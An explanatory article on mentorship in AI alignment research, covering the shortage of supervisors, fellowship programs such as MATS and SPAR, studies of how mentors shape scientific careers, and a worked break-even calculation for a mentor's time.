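# Mentorship and research supervision in alignment research

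## Who supervises alignment researchers, and why supervisors are scarce

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Most people learn to do it by working under someone more experienced, such as a professor, a manager at an AI company, or a researcher who mentors for a few hours a week in a training program. These supervisors are few compared with the newcomers who want their help, and the shortage affects how the field trains and hires.

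Mentoring, supervision and line management overlap, but they carry different authority. A mentor guides a junior researcher's project and judgment, and may have no power over the junior. The relationship lasts for the length of a program or as long as both people want, and the aim is for the junior to learn to do research alone. A supervisor is a mentor who is also formally responsible for the junior's work, often for years, as a doctoral advisor is. Line management is supervision within a job. A line manager assigns tasks, judges performance and has a say in pay and dismissal for as long as the job lasts, and puts the organization's output first. One person can fill all three roles, but juniors also commonly have a line manager who rarely discusses research ideas and a mentor elsewhere who does.

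### The main arrangements

A doctoral student works under one advisor, sometimes two, for roughly three to six years. The advisor often funds part of the work from grants, has to approve the thesis, and writes the reference letters that the student's next job may depend on.

Cohort programs admit a group of fellows together for a fixed period and pair them with mentors. MATS, a large program that has run in Berkeley and London since 2021, offered its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. It also offered each fellow a research manager, a staff member who supports the fellow alongside the mentor. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension phase of 6 to 12 months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time, remote and three months long. It asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and typically looks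 for the research experience of a late doctoral student or a former MATS fellow, so its mentors may have only a little more experience than the people they guide.

AI companies run similar programs. Anthropic planned for its first fellows in 2025 to work full-time with company researchers for six months without becoming employees, so the researchers would mentor them but not be their line managers. The next round starts in January 2027, lasts four months and has five tracks, according to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. OpenAI has a pilot fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, in which outside researchers work with OpenAI mentors.

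Staff researchers at a company, or at an institute such as the nonprofit Redwood Research, have a line manager and usually join a research agenda that someone else has already set. Their supervision has no end date, but it competes for time with the manager's other work.

Independent researchers live on grants and have no supervisor. A funder judges the proposal beforehand and perhaps a report afterwards, but nobody is responsible for reviewing the experiments in between. Researchers get guidance from whoever is willing to give it.

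### How fast the demand for mentors has grown

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run AI safety talent programs, counted over 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in total that year. They put the existing workforce at a few thousand researchers. One year's intake is therefore comparable in size to the whole research workforce, and the field is too young to have many people with long experience. The intake figure overstates the number of new people, because people often go through several programs in turn. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual path as going through SPAR and then MATS.

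Growth rates point the same way, but the size of the gap depends on which rates are used. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and "deployed research talent" by a factor of only 1.25. At those rates, the number of applicants per deployed researcher rises by 44 percent a year. MATS's later counts show slower growth. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists completed applications for five successive cohorts, ending in summer 2026: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. That is an increase of 87 percent over about two years, or about 37 percent a year. If deployed talent grows at Kidd's rate, the number of applicants per deployed researcher then rises by only about 9 percent a year. Kidd does not say what period his rates cover or whether they include unfinished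 applications.

Mentored places are scarce. In a review of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reported that about 600 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 reached the last stage, where each stream (a mentor or small team of mentors, with the fellows working under them) ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants, and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. The cohort had about 100 mentors, or about 1.2 offers per mentor, but this ratio does not show how many fellows each mentor guided, since several mentors can share a stream and, as MATS's *Summer 2026* explains, some fellows join an organization's research group.

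SPAR is larger and has grown faster. Its latest round received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos, which runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve (Kairos, 2026).

A low acceptance rate on its own is weak evidence of a mentor shortage, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply. Kairos thinks this is part of what happened, since many of the extra applications seemed weaker, while the number of strong ones rose more slowly. But some rejected applicants were good enough. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organizations, has a category for "near misses", people who would have suited a program that had no room for them. MATS's waiting list, which is half as long as its list of offers, probably contains a good number of them.

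### What employers told MATS

The fullest account of how the shortage affects hiring comes from MATS, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, think tanks, funding organizations, government bodies, and nonprofit and for-profit safety organizations.

Teichman argues that senior researchers have limited time, so each can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the guidance drops. An organization that grows too quickly risks overwhelming its senior researchers, even when it has money to hire. As a result, such organizations hire only people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set a research agenda and contribute at once. Teichman adds that because a hiring mistake uses up supervision they cannot spare, employers give most weight to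 having worked with a candidate directly or to the word of a colleague they trust, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications.

This is hard on juniors, who must already have had a mentor to get such a reference. Those without a mentor struggle to get the jobs where they would have found one, and each junior who gives up is one fewer potential mentor some years later. Cohort programs partly fill the gap by letting mentors watch a fellow at work for several months. Some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

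By late 2025, AI tools had further raised the level of skill required. Interviewees said that senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code written by AI agents, while juniors often accepted it and built on it until someone had to rewrite all of it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If they are right, there will be fewer paid jobs running the routine experiments on which many juniors have learned the work.

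Teichman calls the report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". MATS picked the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. It interviewed people who hire and fund, but not the juniors they turn away. The report gives no figure for how many juniors one senior can guide, and no measure of the quality that is supposed to fall. MATS also trains and places fellows for a living, so it benefits from a finding that mentoring is scarce. The mechanism is plausible and would explain why organizations with money still hire so cautiously, but the size of the effect is unknown.

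### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS describes what employers want using researcher types from an earlier study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). For that study, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first author uses a pseudonym) held 31 interviews, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link experiments to theory and use their own models of the problem to choose what to test. Iterators are empiricists who run many experiments quickly and learn from each result. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their strength is in communicating and in managing people and projects.

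The types differ in how much of a mentor's time they need. An iterator with proven technical ability can become useful fairly quickly once they have a problem to work on and a community. Amplifiers mostly learn on the job, often in another industry. Connectors need a lot of mentoring because their skill develops through long argument with experienced people, who have little time. They also produce little while they learn.

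In 2024 few employers wanted to hire people mainly for their ideas. Asked whether a "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee answered that "the ideas would have to be really good". Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators to clear it. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first, since most of them existed to pursue one founder's vision and had little use for a second visionary. Organizations of 10 to 30 people gave priority to amplifiers.

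By the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred iterators, and demand for amplifiers was growing. But according to MATS, most of the technical organizations interviewed now expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Part of this change in forecast may come from wording, because the later report describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is harder than linking experiments to theory. A reader who asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up was told that MATS had not expressly assessed them. If employers do turn towards connectors, the mentor shortage will get worse, because connectors take the most mentoring to produce.

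### Is it really mentors that are missing?

Other people in the field blame a lack of money, a lack of organizers and founders, or hiring limits inside large employers. These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because different organizations face different limits.

A lack of money looks like the weakest explanation for the shortage of supervisors in 2026, at least for training programs. Kairos has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and Kairos and Constellation say, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." An earlier lack of money may be one reason why senior researchers are scarce now, though. Kidd complains that grantmakers held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes on purpose, and people whom those organizations did not hire a few years ago are not available as mentors today. Money can also help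 existing mentors do more. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support its newer and less experienced mentors. But grants can't quickly give people several years of research experience.

The case that organizers are scarce is better documented, though still mostly by anecdote. Kairos and Constellation argue that the field is now limited most by a shortage of generalists, meaning the program managers, operators and founders who run projects and institutions. Drawing on their own hiring and on organizations in their networks, they report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships for such roles, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They published these claims to announce a new residency for generalists, which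 is a reason for some caution. MATS has since added a founding and field-building track.

A mentor shortage would also produce dozens of qualified applicants for one research post, so the vacancy figures fit both explanations. But in *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2 times a year, faster than applications from fellows, so willing mentors are not running out. Kidd concludes that founders and training programs are the primary constraint, though he acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest as a founder and less evidence than he would like. The head of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had argued earlier in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that much talent goes unused because existing organizations do not grow fast enough to absorb it. However, people who apply to mentor may not be able to do it, and the employers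 in Teichman's interviews were short of people who could supervise well.

A commenter on Kidd's essay agreed that many more people should start organizations but disagreed that the field cannot grow without them. The commenter thought the best organizations came from people who also wrote a great deal and developed a good model of the problems as they went. If so, founders come largely from the same small pool as mentors, and a senior researcher who leaves to start an organization may have less time for juniors, at least for the first year or two.

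MATS found that some large, well-established employers clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules, not a shortage of mentors, prevented them. Fellowships for non-employees, like Anthropic's, may let senior staff use that spare capacity without waiting for a permanent post to open.

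## What studies of scientific careers show about mentors

A shortage of mentors matters only if mentors change what their juniors go on to do. Alignment research is too young to settle whether they do, because the best studies follow people for decades. The evidence comes from older sciences, mostly mathematics, physics, chemistry and biomedicine, and almost all of it concerns doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after the doctorate).

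### How researchers study the effect of a mentor

Most of these studies start from academic family trees, which are databases of who trained whom. Volunteers compile two of the largest, the Mathematics Genealogy Project and the Academic Family Tree, and archives of doctoral theses supply more. Researchers link the trees to publication and citation records, so they can look up each scientist's mentor, the mentor's other students at the time, the scientist's papers, and any students the scientist later trained. The number of students a scientist trains is called fecundity. Many studies measure success by it because it is easy to count and tends to rise with publications and honors.

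The main difficulty is selection. Strong students seek out strong mentors, who can choose among them, so an eminent professor's students would do well even if the professor taught them nothing.

Comparing the real family tree with randomly shuffled copies of it shows whether a pattern could be chance, but does not account for selection. Matching partly accounts for it by comparing students whose mentors look alike on everything the databases record, such as field, citations and university. This removes recorded differences but not unrecorded ones, such as ambition or a student's reasons for choosing an advisor. A natural experiment uses an outside event that changed some students' mentors for reasons unrelated to the students. This method deals with selection best, but such events are rare and usually disrupt more than the mentoring.

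### Early and late in a mentor's career

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010), Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral studied whether mathematicians resemble their mentors in fecundity, the number of students they train. They used data on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. To estimate the fecundity expected if mentors made no difference, they shuffled the links between mentors and students 1,000 times, keeping each person's graduation date and number of students fixed.

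Mathematicians who trained ten or more students had more success with their early students than their later ones. Students from the first third of these mentors' careers went on to train 29 percent more students than expected, while those from the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Students of mathematicians who trained only one or two people went on to train 37 percent more students than expected, and this held throughout the mentors' careers.

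Busy mentors may give each student less attention as their careers progress. But Malmgren and colleagues also suggest that students who want to train many others may seek out prolific mentors early in those mentors' careers, while less ambitious students come later. The data fit both explanations. The result for mentors who trained few students may also be biased, because an obscure mathematician may be more likely to be listed in a volunteer database if a student became well known.

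A much larger study by Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, points the same way. They examined 250,838 advisor-student pairs at 312 American universities, with doctorates awarded from 2006 to 2019. They counted advisors as early-career up to 10 years after their own doctorate and late-career after 20. They matched students on year of entry, earlier publications and the university's rank, among other things. Students of early-career advisors published more, and more people cited their work. Their odds of getting an American faculty post within five years were 16.2 percent higher than for students of mid-career advisors and 27.5 percent higher than for students of late-career ones.

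Students of older advisors had some advantages too. They were more likely to go on working with the advisor's collaborators after graduation, without the advisor. In some fields, among students who found faculty posts, those with mid- or late-career advisors were more likely to be at highly ranked universities. Students of late-career advisors also scored slightly higher on a measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Hong and colleagues controlled for the advisors' own scores.

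One study could not compare the same advisors early and late in their careers, so its late-career group contains only people who lasted 20 years, while its early-career group includes some who will leave. Malmgren and colleagues avoid this problem because their early and late students come from the same set of prolific mentors. The two studies have different weaknesses, but both found that more senior mentors do not produce better results for the average student.

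### The students of future prizewinners

A mentor's eminence may still matter. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to isolate its effect using data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each mentor who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who never won one but were similar on 11 attributes up to the year of the prize, including citations, productivity, number of students and university rank. They counted only those students of future prizewinners who had graduated before the prize, so the students could not have chosen the mentor because of it.

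In the raw data, these students were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win prizes. In regressions that adjust for many other characteristics of mentor and student, they were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes, 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, and 1.5 times as likely to become "superstars", which requires a prize, election to the Academy, and high citations. The abstract reports a two- to fourfold rise, which is more than most of these estimates support. The adjusted figures could also be too low, because they adjust for the student's own citations, which good mentoring might have raised.

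The design depends on students not knowing about the mentor's special ability. The databases did not record it, but a well-informed student may know who does the best work in a field years before a prize committee does. Ma and colleagues found that both groups of students got first jobs at universities of similar rank. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had the weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37, but they later overtook the other group. This pattern is hard to explain if the prizewinners simply attracted visibly stronger students, though they may still have attracted students who were more patient or who took on harder problems.

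Students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues conclude that success requires intellectual independence. They suggest that prizewinning mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which a student can apply to new problems. But causation may run the other way, since a student who already has good ideas has less reason to work on the mentor's.

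Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, complicate the advice to break away from a mentor. They studied 239,931 mentor-trainee pairs in the biosciences and counted papers in a small set of highly cited journals. During training, people who published in these journals had written a larger share of their papers with their mentor. After graduation, the association reversed. Among people who published in those journals at all, each extra ten percentage points in the share of joint papers was associated with 2.3 to 4.0 percent fewer papers there. The chance of publishing there at all differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

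But people who kept more of their old topics and collaborators in the first three years after graduation later published more in these journals. Keeping ten percentage points more of their old topics was associated with 3.7 percent more such papers in years 4 to 10, and keeping ten points more of their old collaborators with 5.4 percent more. Over longer periods, keeping the old topics was associated with lower output, though in that analysis the researchers measured both over the same years. Zeng and colleagues say that none of this is causal. Their findings are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues if successful researchers start near their mentor's work and leave it gradually.

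### Learning from more than one mentor

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. They estimated how similar two people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers they had written together. They counted trainees as successful if they later trained at least one other person, which 60 percent never did.

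Trainees did better when their two mentors did dissimilar research and their own work drew on both. The number of people a mentor trained per decade also predicted the trainee's success, more strongly for postdoctoral mentors than for doctoral mentors. The mentors' dissimilarity added far less to the model's predictions than either mentor's training rate did. Liénard and colleagues conclude that postdoctoral mentors contribute more. Selection could explain some of this difference, because postdoctoral mentors choose among people who already have a research record, while doctoral mentors have less evidence to judge by.

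In mathematics and neighboring fields, diverse supervision seems to make outcomes more variable. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed 95,502 scientists who earned doctorates after 1945 and before 2000. Those with several supervisors trained more students than those with one. Scientists whose supervisors had more distant intellectual backgrounds were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues reason that combining unrelated expertise often fails but sometimes produces something new.

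Different mentors can also provide different kinds of help. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied holders of career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. The award holders credited research mentors with helping them publish and win grants, but more often credited other people with career and personal support. These are self-reports, so they show who the award holders felt had helped them.

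### Big groups, small groups and the people who leave

Much of the older work on mentors considered only people who stayed in science, which produces survivor bias. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also included those who left, using records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It defined a student's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years before or after the student. A group was big if its size was in the top quarter for that graduation year, and small if it was in the bottom quarter. A student "survived" if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

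In the 1990s, students from big research groups were 30 to 40 percent less likely to stay in academia than students from small ones. Students of more productive mentors were also less likely to stay. But among those who stayed, students from big groups went on to train more students of their own and received more citations a year.

The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as "Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups". According to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), the enlarged dataset covers over 1.5 million researchers. Slashdot's news digest *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that, in the published version, academic survival was 38 to 48 percent lower for big groups between the 1980s and 1995.

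Counting the students who leave academia can reverse the comparison between small and big groups. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives survival rates for physics in 1990 of 61 percent in small groups and 33 percent in big ones. If survivors from small groups train four students each on average and survivors from big groups train six (both numbers are invented for this example), then the survivors among 100 students from small groups would train 244 students in total, compared with 198 for big groups.

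| | Small groups | Big groups |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Survivors | 61 | 33 |
| Later students per survivor (assumed) | 4 | 6 |
| Later students in total | 244 | 198 |
| Later students per person who started | 2.44 | 1.98 |

In this example, survivors from big groups train 50 percent more students on average than survivors from small groups, but small groups are ahead by 23 percent when everyone who started is counted. People who leave have a fecundity of zero by definition, so the average for everyone is the survival rate multiplied by the average for survivors. For big groups to draw level, their survivors would have to train 7.4 students each, which is 61/33, or about 1.85, times as many as survivors from small groups. In the real data, small groups came out ahead in physics and neuroscience when Xing and colleagues counted everyone. In chemistry, big groups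 stayed ahead on fecundity but not on citations.

The survivors' advantage may come from selection rather than better teaching in big groups. Suppose the two sets of 100 students were equally able and learned equally much, but only the best 33 stayed on from the big groups, compared with the best 61 from the small ones. The 33 would have the higher average because fewer of the weaker students were left to lower it. Roberta Sinatra, one of the study's authors, suggests that competition for the mentor's time drives people out of big groups. That is plausible, but the study did not measure time with the mentor, and people who prefer an industry career may choose big groups more often. Sinatra's own group at the IT University of Copenhagen, NERDS, is fairly big, but it says it has several mentors who are not too busy (NERDS, 2025).

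### What happened when Germany expelled its professors

The best causal evidence comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of professors. In 1933 and 1934 it removed about 18 percent of Germany's mathematics professors, including some of the most eminent, according to Times Higher Education. Because the government did not choose whom to dismiss based on how promising their students were, Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, could use the dismissals to estimate how much the quality of a department's professors mattered to its doctoral students.

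An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality, roughly the typical gap between a department and the average one, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It also added 10 points to the chance of becoming a full professor and 16 points to the chance that the student's work would ever be cited. The dismissals hurt students of highly cited professors most.

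This is strong evidence that students do not succeed on talent alone, but weaker evidence about mentoring itself, because a good department also offers courses, seminars, contacts and prestige. Losing an advisor halfway through a thesis is also disruptive in itself, and may do more harm than having a weaker advisor from the start.

A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same dismissals to examine established professors. Their productivity depended on their network of co-authors and was unaffected by the quality of their local colleagues. If so, having good senior researchers nearby matters most to people who don't yet have such a network.

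Scientists' deaths provide another natural experiment, though one about collaborators rather than mentors. The American Economic Association describes work by Azoulay and colleagues on 452 elite scientists who died early between 1975 and 2003. Their co-authors published much less afterwards, but newcomers published more, and the dead scientists' subfields grew by about 7 percent overall. An eminent senior researcher can help close colleagues while keeping outsiders away from a topic.

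### A retracted paper on mentorship

AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan analyzed 2.5 million pairs of junior and senior scientists in *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (2019), an early version of their study. They classed scientists as junior for seven years after their first publication and senior after that. They counted a senior scientist as a mentor if he or she published with a junior scientist in the same discipline and at the same US institution, and they treated mentors with more citations as better mentors.

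A study published in *Nature Communications* on 17 November 2020 used matching and reported that better mentors raised the impact of a junior scientist's later papers by up to 36 percent, while having more female mentors lowered it by up to 35 percent. It suggested that women who stay in science might benefit from male mentors. The journal added a warning to the paper two days later, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature Communications retracts much-criticized paper on mentorship* (2020), and its authors retracted it on 21 December.

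The journal had asked three outside experts to review the work again. According to *Retraction Note* (AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan, 2020), the experts agreed with critics that co-authorship was not a sound measure of mentorship, and added that nobody had validated the measure of mentoring quality. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan maintain that their findings about co-authorship itself are still valid. A reviewer had objected before publication that people become co-authors for many reasons besides mentoring, according to Times Higher Education's *Nature Communications blasted for paper knocking female mentors* (2020). The European Molecular Biology Laboratory argued in its *Statement on recent paper on mentorships in academia* that co-authors from different labs typically discuss only the project in hand, and not the junior researcher's career.

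The study counted people as mentors who may never have given the junior any guidance, and it compounded that mistake by judging them by citations. If scientists cite women's papers less than equally good papers by men, women will look like worse mentors however well they mentor, and their co-authors' careers may suffer from the same bias. Neither a sample of millions nor careful matching corrects for this. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* describes the wider literature on whether a mentor's gender matters as mixed, with studies finding effects in both directions and some finding none.

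The family-tree studies are more reliable because they use recorded training relationships, but they do not observe the mentoring itself. A student's official advisor may leave the daily guidance to a postdoc, and a prize or a long list of students does not measure how well someone teaches. Satisfaction surveys give more direct evidence about the mentoring, but they record how people felt about it more than what it achieved.

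### What transfers to three-month programs

The effect sizes in these studies do not apply to short programs like MATS, where a mentor has 12 weeks to influence a student and not the years a doctoral advisor has. A short program may still change a career in other ways, such as by providing a reference that an employer trusts, but none of these studies measures that.

These studies' measures of success only partly fit alignment research. A researcher who moves to an AI company and never trains anyone would count as a dropout in most of the family-tree studies, even if they did excellent research there. But the number of junior researchers who become mentors still matters in a field short of mentors, and cohort programs could start tracking it now.

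The timing in Ma and colleagues' results is a bigger worry, because the future prizewinners' students were behind for about ten years and MATS has existed only since 2021. If anything similar happens in alignment research, a program that ranks its mentors by their fellows' publications or jobs a year later could get the order wrong.

The findings on career stage are mildly reassuring for alignment research, where mentors mostly lack long experience. But the early-career advisors in Hong and colleagues' study had doctorates and faculty posts, so the result does not cover SPAR mentors who are still doctoral students. The evidence on group size is a reason to be careful about giving one mentor many fellows, though it cannot show what the maximum should be.

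Survivor bias applies to cohort programs in the same way. A program that describes only the careers of alumni who stayed in AI safety, or only those of fellows who reached the extension phase, repeats the error in the table. It should track everyone it admitted, including people who left the field.

Selection is at least as serious a problem as in doctoral training, since MATS accepts only a small share of its applicants and would expect many of those it picks to do well anyway. Ma and colleagues rule out assigning students to mentors at random because it might harm their careers. Unlike a university, a short program that has to turn away good applicants could fill its last few places by lottery among candidates it rates about equally, and then follow both the winners and the losers. This would take several rounds, because with 63 people in each group, the size of MATS's latest waiting list,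 and about half of them staying in the field, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 17 percentage points between the groups in the share who stay.

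## Deciding whether to mentor and whom to take on

A senior researcher who takes on a fellow gives up some research now for a chance that the fellow will do good research later. The lost research is fairly easy to measure, but most of the benefit comes years later, if at all, and goes more to the field than to the mentor. In *What is the right ratio between mentorship and direct work* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn asked members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on AI risk, whether anyone had studied this trade-off in detail. Respondents offered a recorded talk and some rules of thumb, but no study.

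### What a fellow costs a mentor

The most detailed figures on how much time mentoring takes are nearly three years old. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues surveyed a cohort of 63 fellows, about half the size of recent cohorts, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The fellows reported that mentors spent a median of 2 hours and a mean of 3 hours a week communicating with each of them.

Ninety-five percent of the mentors said that spending time on another fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20 percent said it would have left less attention for their other fellows. The cohort had only about 20 mentors, so a few different answers would change the 20 percent figure considerably.

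An hour of mentoring does not always displace an hour of research. One person who replied to Hobbhahn noted that many people can manage only two to five hours of hard thinking a day, and could mentor in the time left over. Another thought that for a researcher with only two meetings a week, adding more could take a lot away from their research. The MATS survey suggests that mentoring did take time from research, since 74 percent of mentors said it competed with the same projects they pursued outside the program, but the survey had no question about whether it used the hours when they could do hard thinking.

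The benefits mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Far fewer mentors made progress on their own research agenda than had expected to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from a ten-week program. On average, mentors estimated that the program had made them 18 percent better at mentoring.

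### A break-even example

A rough calculation shows how much a mentor has to achieve to justify the time. The number of hours is the survey's mean, and the other inputs are illustrative.

Suppose a mentor spends 3 hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, the length of MATS's main phase in summer 2026. That is 36 hours, or 0.018 of a 2,000-hour working year. Suppose also that if the fellow becomes an alignment researcher, each year of their work is worth a quarter of a year of the mentor's, and that this lasts three years. The fellow's career is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 senior years. Mentoring breaks even when it raises the probability of that career by

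0.018 / 0.75 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

The mentor has to change the outcome for about one fellow in 42. If only six months of useful work remain, perhaps because AI will soon do the fellow's job better, the career is worth 0.125 senior years and the threshold rises to 14.4 percentage points, or one fellow in seven.

| Mentor's hours per fellow | Three useful years | One useful year | Six useful months |
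|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (the survey's median, over 12 weeks) | 1.6 points | 4.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 36 (the survey's mean, over 12 weeks) | 2.4 points | 7.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 72 | 4.8 points | 14.4 points | 28.8 points |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a conscientious mentor. The survey counted only time spent communicating with fellows, so it probably missed much of the time mentors spend reading applications and thinking about a project between meetings. The example also leaves out the fellow's own time and the money spent on stipends and computing.

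Other omissions make mentoring look worse than it is. The example leaves out the research the fellow does during the program, what the mentor learns about mentoring, and the juniors the fellow may later train. It also ignores timing. Suppose mentoring only lets the fellow start the same career sooner. If their useful years end on a fixed date, for instance because of advances in AI, starting 26 days earlier is enough to make up for the 36 hours.

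The example also assumes that the fellow's later work adds to what the field would have produced without them. If the fellow takes a job that an almost equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains only the difference between the fellow's work and what that candidate would have done in the job.

### The case for taking someone on

The usual argument for mentoring is that it multiplies a researcher's impact. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a Coefficient Giving staff member argues that a researcher who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. The staff member adds that the argument depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to win over talented people.

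Two senior researchers who would lose research time themselves support the conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks researchers should spend more of their time helping the field grow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, encourages its staff to do so.

The essay's survey evidence supports mentoring less strongly than it supports introducing people to the field. Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023, and 60 percent listed a program or organization it funded among the four main influences on their careers. But 25 percent listed a university group and only 2 percent listed MATS, which was then still new. Coefficient Giving also ran the survey itself and found some respondents through the organizations it was asking about.

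The job market gives a better reason to think one more good researcher adds something. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, so few applicants have what employers want that the best candidate for a post is often much better than the second best. If a mentor trains one more strong candidate, that person may therefore fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone much weaker.

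Fellows sometimes start new research agendas, which the break-even example leaves out. Hobbhahn became a MATS fellow in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". One mentor in the 2023–24 survey credited an earlier cohort with a line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. If a new organization is worth ten years of a senior researcher's time, that equals the time needed to mentor about 550 fellows for 36 hours each. But these are the successes people remember, and nobody has counted how many fellows it took to produce them.

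Fellows also help with the mentor's current research. One mentor in the survey said a project was getting done that otherwise would not have been. But one of the people who answered Hobbhahn found it "surprisingly hard" to hand over simple tasks, and the survey's disappointed first-time mentors seem to have found the same. A researcher who mainly wants an assistant should probably hire one.

### The case against

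Some researchers have ideas that almost nobody else would have, and for them the example greatly overstates the case for mentoring. If a mentor's research is worth ten times that of a typical senior researcher, the fellow's year is worth a fortieth of the mentor's instead of a quarter. The threshold becomes 24 points with three useful years left. With six months left it is over 100 points, so the fellow's later career could never make up for the mentor's lost research. But the better records of future prizewinners' students suggest that such people may also be unusually good mentors. Such a researcher might reasonably mentor only people who could carry on the work that nobody else is doing.

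Many fellows would probably have done well without a mentor. In the 2023–24 cohort, 24 percent of fellows said that without MATS they would have spent that winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 percent said they would have done alignment research with one. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, 10 percent of respondents said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. These gains are useful, but most respondents did not report them.

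The strongest applicants are not always the best ones to take, because a mentor may make less difference to them. Mentoring can add at most 10 percentage points for an applicant who has a 90 percent chance of a research career without help, compared with up to 60 for one who has a 40 percent chance. Programs and mentors mostly ask how good an applicant is, and seldom how much a mentor would help. But if a few people produce most of the valuable research, a small improvement in one of them may be worth more than an additional career of ordinary quality.

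The case against mentoring is much stronger on short timelines, where AI soon matches or exceeds human researchers. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who expected this by 2028 guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. Another commenter replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. A third thought that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that helping others understand the risks matters more. If that is right, it matters less whether AI overtakes new people at research, but much of what a research mentor teaches also matters less.

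### Does automation make juniors less worth training?

Experiments with AI coding assistants mostly do not support the view, held by the employers whom MATS interviewed, that AI tools help experienced engineers much more than juniors. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which an assistant raised productivity by 26 percent on average. Most of the gain went to juniors, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 percent, although the developers believed they had worked faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in a call center where an AI assistant also helped novices and less skilled staff most.

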